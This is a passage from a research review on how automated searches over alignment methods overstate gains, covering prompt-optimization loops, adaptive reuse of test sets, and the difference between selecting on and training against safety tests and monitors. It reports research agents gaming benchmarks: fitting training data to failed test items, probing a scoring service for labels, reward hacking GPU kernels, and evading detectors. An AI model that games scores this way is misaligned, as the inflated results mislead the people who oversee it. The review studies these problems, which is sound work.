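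The two groups of judges were trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model from the same family, and may share the verdict-only judges' preferences. When the researchers asked a different judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94% of the stories that the gold judge rated highly opened with the same line.

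### From text answers to research methods

The candidates in all of these experiments are text answers from one language model, before or after training, whereas a search over alignment methods compares whole training procedures. Proxies are still likely to fail on unfamiliar answers in such a search, because a new training method can change the style of the answers that a benchmark's judge has to grade. Raychev and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set is a poor guide to how well it grades answers optimized against it. A team that checked its judge on the untrained model's answers should check it again on the winning method's answers.

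The coefficients α and β are specific to a particular pair of reward models, so their values do not transfer to safety benchmarks, and nobody has estimated them for one. The number of methods tried is also a poor measure of how far a search has moved, because agents that build on each other's code do not draw independently.

A search for methods also has only one winner, whereas the smooth curves in these experiments are averages over hundreds of prompts, each with its own winner. The riddle is a better picture of a single search, since its gold score went from 0.48 to −0.34 and then up to 0.55 as n grew. The real safety of the winner among 150 methods could be well above or below the average curve. Its benchmark score would also include sampling noise, which the proxies in these experiments lack.

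The experimenters could see the peak because they had a gold score for every answer. A safety team has no such score, but it may be able to run a few careful evaluations with human judges. Khalaf and colleagues use a sample of true scores to choose the best n, and a team could do something similar by evaluating the leading method after 10, 50 and 150 candidates. Three evaluations can't locate a peak precisely, and with one winner at each stage they would be noisy, but they would give the team some direct evidence of whether the target was rising along with the leaderboard.

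## Experiments on loops that keep whatever scores better

Gao and colleagues could measure the fall in the gold score because a larger model supplied the target. Researchers who study hill-climbing loops use a simpler target, scoring the loop's winner again on a large set of questions that the loop has never used. This measures how much luck a search accumulates when each experiment builds on the last. The best-of-n experiments could not measure this because their answers were independent draws.

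The usual rule in these loops is to keep a change if it scores better, and it is hard to beat. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six research agents 100 steps on each of 18 machine learning tasks, showing them only validation scores and testing the final code on held-out data. On a scale where 1 is the metric's full range, the agent with the plain keep-if-better rule improved the test metric by 0.192 on average, and the best of the five more elaborate agents improved it by 0.193. These averages probably overstate the gains of all six agents, because the study counted any result below the baseline as zero.

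### The loop

Hu and Tang start with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." A small language model, usually Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, follows it to answer questions. Each generation of the loop has three steps:

1. The same model reads the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction.
2. The loop scores each version on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, reusing the same items in every generation.
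3. If the best version scores higher than the current instruction (the *incumbent*), it becomes the new incumbent.

After 20 generations, the loop has tried about 80 versions. The researchers also score instructions on 600 items that the loop never uses. The three tasks are TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting customer messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

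### Most later changes do harm

In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items to see what the loop was choosing from. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-generation candidates were real improvements. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Rewrites by stronger models were about as harmful as those by weaker models.

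A loop that sees mostly harmful changes will overestimate the ones it accepts. Suppose a candidate is truly 10 points worse than the incumbent, and the measured difference has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The loop accepts the candidate only when noise in its favor exceeds 10 points, which happens 16% of the time. When accepted, the candidate looks 5 points better on average, so the loop overestimates it by 15 points. Hu and Tang picked the best of four candidates using 16 selection items, then measured its lead over the others on held-out items. The held-out lead was between 1% and 51% of the lead on the selection items.

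Whole loops did less damage than this suggests because they accepted few changes. In the main study, 32 loops with 16 selection items accepted 69 changes, about two per loop. Thirteen of these changes lowered held-out accuracy by at least 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement.

### The gap over 20 generations

The table gives the incumbent's selection score minus its held-out accuracy, in points, after subtracting the same difference for the starting instruction.

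| Selection items | Generations 1–3 (up to 12 candidates) | Generations 4–10 (up to 40) | Generations 11–20 (up to 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The gap grew roughly as much as the bell-curve model predicts. Between the first three generations and the last ten, the expected maximum κ for the number of candidates tried so far rises by a factor of about 1.7, while the gap rose by a factor of 1.8 with 16 items and 2.0 with 64.

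The simplest formula assumes that all 80 candidates are equally good and have independent errors. With 16 items, it gives a final gap of 26 to 30 points at accuracies of 25% to 65%. The actual gap was smaller because most later candidates were much worse than the incumbent, so they had little chance of winning by luck, and because the candidates shared part of their error.

Increasing the number of items from 16 to 256 cut the final gap by a factor of eight, although it cuts the noise in a score by only a factor of four. This is also consistent with the bell-curve model.

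### Lock-in

Reusing a test set has an effect that the bell-curve model does not describe. The current best candidate won partly by luck on the particular items in the set, and every later candidate has to beat that lucky score. Hu and Tang call this suspected effect *lock-in*.

Suppose the incumbent's real accuracy is 60%, but it got 12 of the 16 selection items right. A rewrite with a real accuracy of 65% has to get at least 13 right to replace it, which happens about 13% of the time if its errors are unrelated to the incumbent's. If the incumbent had got 10 right, close to its real accuracy, the rewrite would have replaced it 49% of the time.

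Lock-in therefore acts as a hidden threshold. It protects the loop from harmful changes and slows the gap's growth, but it may also block real improvements. The size of the effect depends on how much of the luck in the incumbent's score carries over to its successors. A rewrite that keeps most of the wording will probably get many of the same items right.

The evidence for lock-in is indirect. When a loop with 16 items replaced an incumbent it had selected, the measured gain exceeded the real gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points in a model that assumes fresh items each time. With 64 items, the figures were 1.9 and 3.7 points. In the runs where the researchers scored every candidate, the share of candidates that looked better than the incumbent fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in the last ten.

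It is less clear that lock-in does any harm. The share of candidates that really were better by more than 1.8 points fell almost as fast, from 32% to 2.3%. Another 14% of late candidates had held-out gains between 0 and 1.8 points, which could be small improvements that the loop missed or measurement error. Drawing new selection items in every generation removes the incumbent's accumulated luck from the next comparison. Hu and Tang tried this in only one setting, with three runs, and the final instruction was no better.

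### The hypotheses that failed

Hu and Tang fixed five hypotheses in a dated plan before their main study of 336 runs. (They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 runs had finished.)

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More selection items lead to larger real gains | True on TREC (10.5 and 6.4 points more for the two models with 256 items than with 16), not on GSM8K (1.6 ± 2.2) |
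| More selection items lead to a smaller gap | True in three of four settings, and just short of significance on Banking77 |
| Loops with 16 items leave the model worse than it started on Banking77 | Not confirmed (a change of −0.6 ± 0.7 points) |
| A threshold calibrated on earlier runs beats keep-if-better | Not confirmed (2.1 ± 1.1 points worse) |
| Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half beats keep-if-better | Not confirmed (1.6 ± 1.2 points worse) |

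An earlier exploratory study suggested that small selection sets make Banking77 instructions worse, with an average loss of 5.4 points over three runs. In the main study's eight new runs, real performance ended about where it began, while selection scores rose by 12.5 points. The gap was large, but there was no sign of overoptimization.

The failure of the stricter acceptance rules is surprising because the calibrated threshold gained 0.77 points per decision over keep-if-better when the researchers tested it on single decisions with 16 fresh items. Lock-in may explain the difference, since reusing items already creates a threshold in the loop. The study could reliably detect only improvements of about 3.2 points or more, so a smaller benefit is still possible. Ordinary significance tests did worse on TREC. With 16 items, they accepted only three changes in 32 loops and missed most of the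 available improvement.

### Prompt optimizers and strong starting points

Part of the gain in these loops comes from replacing a very poor starting instruction. With a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the first generation produced 90% to 112% of the final gain. Hu and Tang therefore started some runs from an instruction that earlier runs had already improved. These runs are closer to a search where the easy gains are gone.

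They also tested two prompt optimizers published by other researchers. GEPA studies failures on training examples, writes new instructions, and returns the one with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed list of instructions and then searches among them using validation scores. The table gives the gain in points implied by each system's own selection score, followed by the real gain on held-out items.

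| System and task | 16 items: reported, real | 256 items: reported, real |
|---|---|---|
| Loop, strong start, TREC | 14.8, −1.5 | 6.0, 4.6 |
| Loop, strong start, Banking77 | 11.7, 0.2 | 3.6, 2.0 |
| GEPA, strong start, TREC | 25.0, 1.6 | 3.0, 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start, Banking77 | 25.0, 4.1 | 3.7, 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence start, TREC | 11.2, 5.8 | 12.1, 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence start, Banking77 | 5.0, −1.6 | 2.5, 0.1 |

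These figures describe the scores the optimizers select on. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so they do not have this bias.

GEPA also shows that spending a fixed budget on more candidates instead of more validation items can inflate the reported gain without increasing the real one. Starting from a one-sentence prompt on TREC, with a budget of 2,250 scored answers, it built a pool of 91 candidates with 16 validation items and only 9 with 256. The real gains were almost the same, at 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256, but the reported gains were 45.0 and 17.0. The earlier worked example, which compared 600 methods on short tests with 150 on longer ones, had the same pattern.

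GEPA's gap also grew faster than the bell-curve formula predicts. Hu and Tang used the number of candidates in the pool and the noise in their scores to predict how much each reported gain would exceed the real one. With 16 items and 1,000 scored answers, the actual excess was 1.1 to 1.4 times the prediction. With budgets of 2,000 to 2,750, it was 1.5 to 1.9 times the prediction. For MIPROv2 with 16 items, the actual excess was smaller than predicted. A likely reason is that GEPA builds its pool by selecting on the validation set, so lucky candidates shape later ones, whereas MIPROv2's list is fixed in advance. But the two systems also differ in other ways, and each result averages only five runs.

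This can be consistent with lock-in, which makes each accepted step less misleading than a fresh-item model predicts. The formula for GEPA concerns the total gap at the end of a search, and many small overstatements can add up to a large one.

Hu and Tang correct the reported gain by scoring the loop's first and last instructions on 64 items that it never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 items already uses. It removed the average bias of 10.8 points and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so detecting improvements of a few points would take a few hundred items. Shrinking each accepted gain by its estimated reliability needs no extra evaluations and removed most of the average bias. But in individual settings the corrected gains were wrong by −8.5 to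 +5.8 points, because the luck that builds up in the incumbent affects all later candidates equally and does not appear in the differences between them.

### Selected code and selected ideas

These loops reuse the exact instruction that won, whereas a search for research methods often aims to find an idea that someone can implement again elsewhere. Ning and colleagues found that selected programs outperformed fresh implementations of the same ideas. That lead is the part of a winner's advantage that comes from the program rather than the idea. They collected 3,048 implementation attempts and made the main comparison on 18 of their 31 tasks. Each task had four fixed ideas, such as early stopping or filtering out features. For each idea, agents wrote five programs for selection and twelve more as an independent reference.

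The researchers picked the idea with the best average score, kept its best program, and tested that program on data not used in the selection. Its average lead was 0.38 accuracy points when agents had a small fixed number of model calls, and 0.45 when they worked in an open editing session. The 95% intervals were wide, at 0.08 to 0.82 and 0.05 to 1.12.

In the open editing sessions, one task supplied 97% of the total among implementations that a model judged faithful to the idea. Removing that task cut the average from 0.33 points to 0.01.

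The score that an agent sees during development overstates how good the idea is by more, because it also includes luck on the development data. The average fresh implementation scored 0.61 points below that score with fixed calls and 1.12 points below it in open sessions. Part of the drop comes from a change in the amount of training data between the two tests.

Some of the winning program's advantage was real. Among programs for the same idea, those that scored better on development data tended to score better on final data too (the correlation was 0.59 in one set-up and 0.68 in the other). But this advantage comes from the code, not the idea, so a developer should not expect it from a new implementation.

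Without an option to keep the baseline, the chosen idea was worse than the baseline on 33% of tasks with fixed calls and 22% in open sessions. Adding the option halved these figures, but it also led to a useful idea being rejected on 28% of tasks with fixed calls and 17% in open sessions.

### Agents that build on false wins

Research agents often decide for themselves whether a result is an improvement and choose the next experiment accordingly, instead of following a fixed acceptance rule. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Open-Endedness Bench* from the logs of 119 existing agent runs. They used a language model to extract the agents' claims, then compared the claims with logged results in two benchmarks.

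In the nanoGPT speedrun, where agents try to train a small language model faster, only 16% of the results that agents called improvements had beaten the run's best so far. The agents built on 91% of these claimed improvements, so 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on an improvement that was not real. Shi and colleagues explain that repeating the same configuration changed the loss by more than most changes to the configuration did. If each logged result comes from a single noisy run, some of the 16% will also be luck.

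The agents' claims were no more useful on Chip-Bench, a hardware design benchmark, where 29% of claimed improvements were real, compared with 31% of the results on which the agent gave no verdict.

Later attempts also brought smaller gains. On Chip-Bench, the fourth and later tries of an idea made up 36% of experiments and won about as often as the first three, but they supplied only 10% of the real gain. Gains in Hu and Tang's loops shrank too after the first rewrite. When real improvements shrink and the test stays the same, the score becomes less reliable, so continued search on one benchmark depends more on luck.

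### A loop that rewrites its own research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger loop, called AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the code of a research agent. The rewritten agent works on a set of AI research tasks, and the loop keeps it if its grade is the highest so far. In eight days, the loop made 99 proposals and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

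The research agents see only public scores while they work, and their grade comes from private test data, so they cannot optimize the grade directly. The outer loop is still exposed to the winner's curse, because the private grade becomes the proxy once the loop selects on it. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single lucky grade can lead the loop to adopt a worse agent, which every later rewrite then has to beat.

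Tests on four outside benchmarks suggest that much of the improvement was real, since the final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four. However, the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of them, so the last rises in the grade did not carry over to every benchmark.

The loop also produced a rule meant to guard against lucky scores. It subtracted a penalty from each solution's score based on its distance from the median of the top solutions. The penalty never changed the solutions' ranking, so the rule altered no choices when the researchers replayed it on past runs.

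### Errors that held-out items share

Hu and Tang's loops use the same rule to grade the selection items and the held-out items, so they are good evidence of how sampling noise accumulates but provide very little evidence about validity error.

Their main study may understate even the effect of noise in looser searches. The four failures that the model read came from a separate pool, so it could not write instructions to fit the selection items. In the earlier exploratory runs, the failures came from the selection set itself, and the final gap with 16 items was 16.5 points instead of 13.6, a difference within the measurement error.

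Shi and colleagues found agents cheating in PostTrainBench, where the task is to train a small model for a given test. Some agents checked which test items the model had failed, wrote training data to cover them, and tested it again. Among agents based on two of the six models, this accounted for 22 of 24 instances of cheating. Agents based on GPT models cheated less, mostly by rerunning one recipe with different random seeds and keeping the best score.

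The rate of cheating depended heavily on the task. The researchers' method flagged 10 of 14 runs on a test of function calling and none of 15 on a maths competition. This supports the earlier point that a developer can't use the exploit rate on one benchmark to estimate the rate on another.

Of these studies, Srikanth and colleagues' test of AIDE² on GPU kernels comes closest to measuring validity error. GPU kernels are small programs that each carry out one operation of a neural network. Each agent optimized its kernels for speed in isolation. The researchers then trained three networks with the kernels and checked how much of the speedup remained. They counted an agent as reward hacking when its speedup in isolation did not lead to a corresponding speedup in training.

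This happened in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and network for the starting agent, 39% for the agent from step 47, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-engineered agent. The drop from 55% to 32% is nine combinations, about two standard errors if the combinations were independent. The final agent had only three fewer cases than the human-engineered one. Selection did not use kernel tasks, so the decline is some evidence that selecting on a broad set of hidden tests need not make agents better at gaming scores. These results do not show how the gap between isolated and delivered speed changes as one agent tries more kernels.

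## Whether selecting on a metric behaves like training on it

A developer can train a model to pass a safety test, or train several models without the test and keep one that passes. Both raise the score, but training on the test pushes the model directly towards whatever the test rewards, including ways of passing that aren't safe. A search by automated agents looks like the second approach, because the agents propose methods and keep the ones that score well, but whether it behaves that way depends on how the agents use the scores.

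### Screening a list of ideas

Matt MacDermott has argued that selecting on a metric is very different from training on it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on training models against detectors of bad behaviour, summarizes his example. A developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which would produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a failing model's weights would make it pass.

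Suppose the developer picks ideas at random, trains a model with each, and stops at the first one that passes. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 produce aligned models, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 produce misaligned models, and 90 of those also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

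Here that is 1:9 × 9, or 1:1. The last factor is the *likelihood ratio* of the test.

If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, the easiest way for training to reduce the penalty on a misaligned model is to make the small change that lets it pass. Nearly every model then passes, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. This result is a guess about what training would do, while the screening result follows from the assumptions.

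Screening helps little when few of the ideas on the list work. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Screening also means training more models. In the first example 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train 5.6 on average to get one that passes.

The example assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. Real ideas come from the same researchers and use similar models, so they may mostly succeed or mostly fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that 19% of ideas work or that only 1% do. The average is still 10%, but a model that passes has a 68% chance of being aligned in the first case and 8% in the second, or 38% overall. If either every idea works or none does, testing until something passes leaves the chance of alignment at 10%. The number of failures is then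 evidence, because a pass on the first attempt would mean a 50% chance of alignment, but a pass after one failure would mean only 10%.

A research search also differs from the example because it takes the highest-scoring answer instead of the first one that passes. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines η(s) as the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. Picking the best of more answers makes the chosen answer less likely to be misaligned if η falls as the score rises, and more likely if η rises. Even if most models that pass a test are aligned, η can still rise among the very highest scores, where the exploits are.

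### A limit on how far selection can go

A more general bound also gives reason to expect selection to be gentler than training. If a share q of the pool is of some kind, the winner of n independent draws is of that kind with probability at most nq, because the winner can be of that kind only if at least one draw is. Selection therefore makes any outcome at most n times as likely as before. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, so the winner's distribution is at most ln n nats from the starting distribution. For 150 candidates the limit is 5.0 nats, compared with the exact figure of 4.0 given earlier.

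Suppose one candidate in a million has learned to recognize the test and behave well only there. A search over 150 candidates has at most a 0.015% chance of selecting such a model, however well such models score. Gradient training has no such limit, because a long enough run can supply the 13.8 nats needed to raise the chance from one in a million to nearly one.

The limit protects only against candidates rarer than about one in n. If 1% of methods exploit the benchmark, a pool of 150 will probably contain one, and selection will pick it. The limit also assumes the candidates are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An automated research pipeline can break that assumption in several ways, each of which makes selection more like training.

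### When scores shape the next candidate

For a list of n candidates chosen before anyone sees a score, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use a standard result. The chance that any of the n scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

2n·exp(−2ε²N)

where N is the number of test items. With 150 candidates and 200 pass-or-fail items, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 15 points of the truth. The possible error grows like √(ln n / N).

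This guarantee fails once the analyst uses the scores to build a new candidate. Blum and Hardt show how with an attack on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. A version of it for a test of 200 yes-or-no questions has four steps:

1. Submit 150 sets of random answers.
2. Look at the 150 scores.
3. Reverse every answer in any set that scored below half.
4. Answer each question by a majority vote of the 150 sets.

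All the sets are random guesses, so the vote's real accuracy on new questions is 50%. The scores of random guessers have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the best of the 150 scores about 59% by luck. After the reversals, the average set scores 52.8%, and a majority vote of 150 such sets is right about 75% of the time. That is 25 points above the vote's real accuracy, which exceeds the 15-point limit for a fixed list.

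(Blum and Hardt throw away the sets that scored below half instead of reversing them. That uses about half as many votes and gains about 19 points.)

The vote's gain is roughly Φ(√(2n/πN)) − ½, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) includes the same square root in an example where an analyst fits a linear model to pure noise. For small n, the vote's gain grows like √(n/N) instead of √(ln n / N).

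| Sets of random answers (200 questions) | Gain of the best set | Gain of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 8 | 15 |
| 150 | 9 | 25 |
| 500 | 11 | 40 |

The vote also needs more test data. Limiting the best set's lucky gain to 5 points takes about 700 questions for 150 sets and 830 for 300, while the same limit for the vote takes about 6,000 and 12,000. Dwork and colleagues point out that one round of adaptation is enough to cause the damage. The analyst in this example submits all 150 sets before looking at any scores, then adapts once.

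Blum and Hardt tested the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which were used to compute the leaderboard score. The final submission's leaderboard score was strongly biased, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the same construction and calls it "overfitting by ensembling".

The two cases differ in how much information the analyst can get from the scores. With a fixed list, the scores determine only which of the 150 candidates wins, and ln 150 is 5.0. In an adaptive search, a score on 200 questions can take 201 values, so 150 exact scores could lead the analyst to as many as 201^150 different final candidates, a number whose natural logarithm is about 795. This is a loose upper limit because most of those paths are very unlikely, but ln n is still the wrong count for an adaptive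 search.

Blum and Hardt use this kind of counting to design a safer leaderboard, the Ladder, which shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin and otherwise repeats the old score. Even without a margin, only about six of 150 random submissions would set a new record, so the analyst learns far less than from seeing every score. Methods like this for reusing a test set, including the one in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), limit overfitting by restricting what the analyst sees.

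More detailed feedback has the opposite effect. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) repeats the majority-vote attack on a leaderboard that reports the best entry under each of many weightings, and compares this leaderboard with one that reports a single best score. With 36 dimensions to weight, the attacker could learn the lucky and unlucky results of all 4,095 random predictors from the first leaderboard, and then submitted the predictors' majority vote. A safety search that shows agents a separate score for every benchmark, or a list of the items a model failed, also gives them more to adapt to than a single score would.

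### How close real searches come to the worst case

Most people who adapt to a leaderboard are not attacking it. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a Kaggle competition on photo quality with 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams. The top 50 entries did slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on the private test, and the difference was within normal variation. Dwork and colleagues cite other Kaggle competitions where the final test revealed significant overfitting, so the photo competition is not proof that adaptation is harmless.

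Blum and Hardt suggest why it often is. An analyst who uses the test only to check whether a new entry clearly beats the old one is in effect running the Ladder without knowing it. This fits the earlier results on instruction loops. The gap grew about as fast as the bell-curve model predicts under Hu and Tang's keep-if-better rule, but faster than that for GEPA.

An agent searching for training methods also has less control over the answers than the attacker, who chooses each one directly. The agent chooses only a method, and the trained model gives the answers, so it is harder to turn 150 scores into a set of correct answers. But agents do something similar to voting when they test many small changes and merge all the ones that appeared to help. If most of those gains were luck on the same 200 items, the merged method's score can include luck from each change. How much it includes depends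 on whether the changes affect the answers independently, and nobody seems to have measured this for safety methods.

Some agents do control the answers directly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents the task of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. Some of them found the correct label for an uncertain item by submitting both possible answers, with everything else unchanged, and seeing which scored higher.

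### Passing the winning model on

The agents of Wen and colleagues also found a way to make luck accumulate in a model's weights. In the extreme case, an agent repeated three steps:

1. Train the same method with many random seeds.
2. Keep the model with the best test score.
3. Use that model to train the next generation of models.

The first two steps are ordinary best-of-n selection. The third makes the loop resemble training, because each generation starts from the result of the last. If a search runs r generations with n candidates in each, the limit on how far selection can move the outcome rises from ln n to r·ln n nats. Ten generations of 15 models can therefore move it by up to 27 nats, compared with 5.0 for picking the best of the same number of unrelated models.

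The same difference appears in the scores. Suppose that test scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, entirely through luck on the particular test items, and that each new generation inherits half of its parent's lead over the parent's own generation. The best of 150 unrelated models scores about 5 points too high. In the loop, the best of 15 models leads its generation by 3.5 points, so the average rises by 1.7 points per generation and the winner of the tenth generation scores about 19 points too high. In practice the variation between seeds might shrink after a few generations, which would slow the growth. Wen and colleagues don't report how much the loop raised the score in their runs.

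*Evolution strategies* are a machine learning training method built on this idea. They make small random changes to a model's weights, score each change, and move the weights towards the changes that scored better, without needing a gradient of the score. One of the most successful methods the agents invented used evolution strategies to refine the strong model, with a score based on how consistent its answers were on unlabelled training examples. Selection among small variations is therefore a form of training whenever the next variations start from the winners. It is less efficient than gradient descent, but with enough rounds it can find the same exploits.

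Limiting submissions would weaken the loop, but Wen and colleagues found that a limit suppressed such hacks only when it was very strict, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still produced the same hacks.

### Agents trained on earlier results

A developer can also use the scores to train the agent that proposes the methods. Wen and colleagues suggest training future agents on the current agents' logs, since the logs record failures that researchers rarely publish. An agent trained on those logs could avoid wasting time on ideas that don't work.

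An agent trained on past winners could also learn what scores well for the wrong reasons. The ln n limit bounds how far selection moves the winner from the agent's normal proposals, but training changes those proposals. Suppose training raises the share of proposals that exploit the benchmark from 0.1% to 1%. By the earlier formula for rare exploits, the chance that a search of 150 contains one rises from 14% to 78%, with no change to the search itself. No single search would reveal the problem, because each would look like ordinary selection from a list.

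The outcome depends on which results the developer trains on. If the developer rewards the score that the search selected on, the agent learns to produce high scores, so the pipeline indirectly trains on the metric. If the developer rewards only methods that also perform well on a benchmark the agents never see, training could make exploits rarer. But that benchmark would then become part of the training signal and gradually lose its value as an independent check.

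### When training on the test is the better choice

MacDermott's example holds the share of aligned models fixed at 10%, but training on a test can change that share too. By Bayes' rule, however the models are trained, the chance that a model that passes the test is aligned depends on both the share of models that come out aligned and how well the test still separates them from the rest. Training that makes the test less informative can still raise that chance if it makes alignment common enough.

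| Use of the test | Share aligned before the test | Likelihood ratio | Share aligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training, which only teaches models to pass | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Training, which also makes more models aligned | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| The same, and the test keeps some value | 40% | 2 | 57% |
| The same, but misaligned models now pass more often | 40% | ½ | 25% |

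The result in the fourth row is better than the result of screening. This could happen if the developer uses the test early in training, when the model is too weak to fake a pass and becoming aligned is the easiest way to do well. The result in the last row could arise from a test that rewards a model for admitting few mistakes, because an honest model with minor faults would admit them and score worse than a dishonest model that hid its own.

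The developer's budget also matters, because someone who can afford only one training run can't screen at all. In the first row, their model would have a 10% chance of being aligned and would probably fail the test, so any kind of training that raises that chance to 40% would be better for them.

The disagreement therefore depends on facts that the example assumes. MacDermott is right about tests that, at every stage of training, a model can get around with a small change. His argument doesn't show that training on a test is always worse than selecting on it, and the table doesn't show that training is often better, since its figures for training are invented and nobody knows the real ones for a safety benchmark.

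Developers can also screen ideas by running the test on trial models that take little compute to train, dropping the kinds of method that fail, and using the rest for the final model. This wastes fewer runs than drawing ideas at random, but it is also the first step towards an adaptive search, because the scores now determine which ideas developers try next.

### Can a developer iterate against a detector?

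Some researchers doubt that developers can improve alignment by repeatedly changing training until a detector stops finding problems. At that point, the developer can't tell whether the model has improved or has only stopped triggering the detector. Optimists reply that the developer can keep looking for more robust detectors, or for ways of training that don't defeat them. The doubters answer that this requires a trustworthy way to tell real progress from hidden failure, which the developer lacked at the start.

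A detector that played no part in training helps settle the question in a particular case. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes an exchange about such held-out detectors between Bronson Schoen and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Schoen considers the held-out detector the essential part of any plan to train directly on a model's internal activations, since that training may leave nothing else to check. Nanda replies that there are many kinds of detector, and that one may still detect a model that has learned to evade another.

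Both positions depend on how often the detectors fail on the same models. Suppose that after training against one test, every model passes it but only 10% are aligned. A second test with the same 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would bring the aligned share back to 50% among the models that pass both. If learning to evade the first test also taught the models to evade the second, the second test would give no information. The hidden benchmark in the study by Chen and colleagues has the same weakness.

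Nanda is more worried about detectors that the developer retrains during training than about frozen ones. Training against a frozen detector teaches the model to evade that detector, and the developer may be able to train a new one afterwards. Regular retraining could teach the model to hide from detectors in general. The same concern applies to the suggestion from Marklund and colleagues to revise the benchmark whenever someone finds a method that games it. With a fixed list of methods, revising the test and rescoring the list is safe because the candidates can't adapt. If winners pass on their weights, or the agents learn from past scores, later candidates can adapt to each revision.

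Few experiments address these questions directly. Training against monitors can produce either honest behaviour or evasion, and Cundy found in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that the detector's accuracy is critical to which one results. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that monitors which pass more signal into training suppress cheating better but are evaded more often. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained some models on a safety metric, selected others by the same metric, and then compared the two groups on a separate measure. The closest evidence comes from learned reward models, where best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning gave broadly similar results for the same gain in the proxy score.

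### Where a pipeline falls between the two

Most automated searches fall between screening a fixed list and training on the metric. The table lists features that a developer can check.

| Feature | Closer to screening | Closer to training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the candidates | A list fixed in advance | Agents read earlier scores and adjust |
| Feedback to the agents | Pass or fail, or new records only | Exact scores, or results for each item |
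| What a winner passes on | The idea, which someone trains again from scratch | Its weights, or labels and data it produced |
| The agent that proposes methods | Its training did not use this metric | Its training rewarded methods that scored well on this metric |
| How easily a failing candidate could pass | Only by becoming safer | By a small change that leaves it unsafe |

These features don't form a single scale, and one can outweigh the rest. For example, an agent that submits predictions and sees exact scores can recover the correct labels one by one, even if no model inherits anything from another.

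The search by Chen and colleagues falls somewhere between selection and training. Its agents adapted to earlier scores, but each method trained the same small starting model, so the winners passed on code and ideas rather than weights that happened to score well. The seed loop in the study by Wen and colleagues is much closer to training, although its agents saw only a score.

A developer can partly undo the effects of inheritance by retraining with the winning method from the original model, using new seeds, and scoring the result on new items. This removes the luck that has built up in the weights and in the choice of items, but an exploit that is part of the method will remain because retraining will reproduce it.

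## What automated alignment research runs have shown

In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which copies of its Claude models searched for alignment methods with little human direction. Wen and colleagues set the agents one research problem in April, and Chen and colleagues set them ten in August. Both searches raised the proxy a lot, but it is harder to tell how much the target rose. The best evidence comes from side experiments in the August study, in which Chen and colleagues took methods that had done well on one test and scored them on others.

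### Weak-to-strong supervision

The April problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for the task people may one day face of supervising systems more capable than themselves. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one 0.5 billion, and their main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

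PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is a model's performance on test data, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has a PGR of 0.75.

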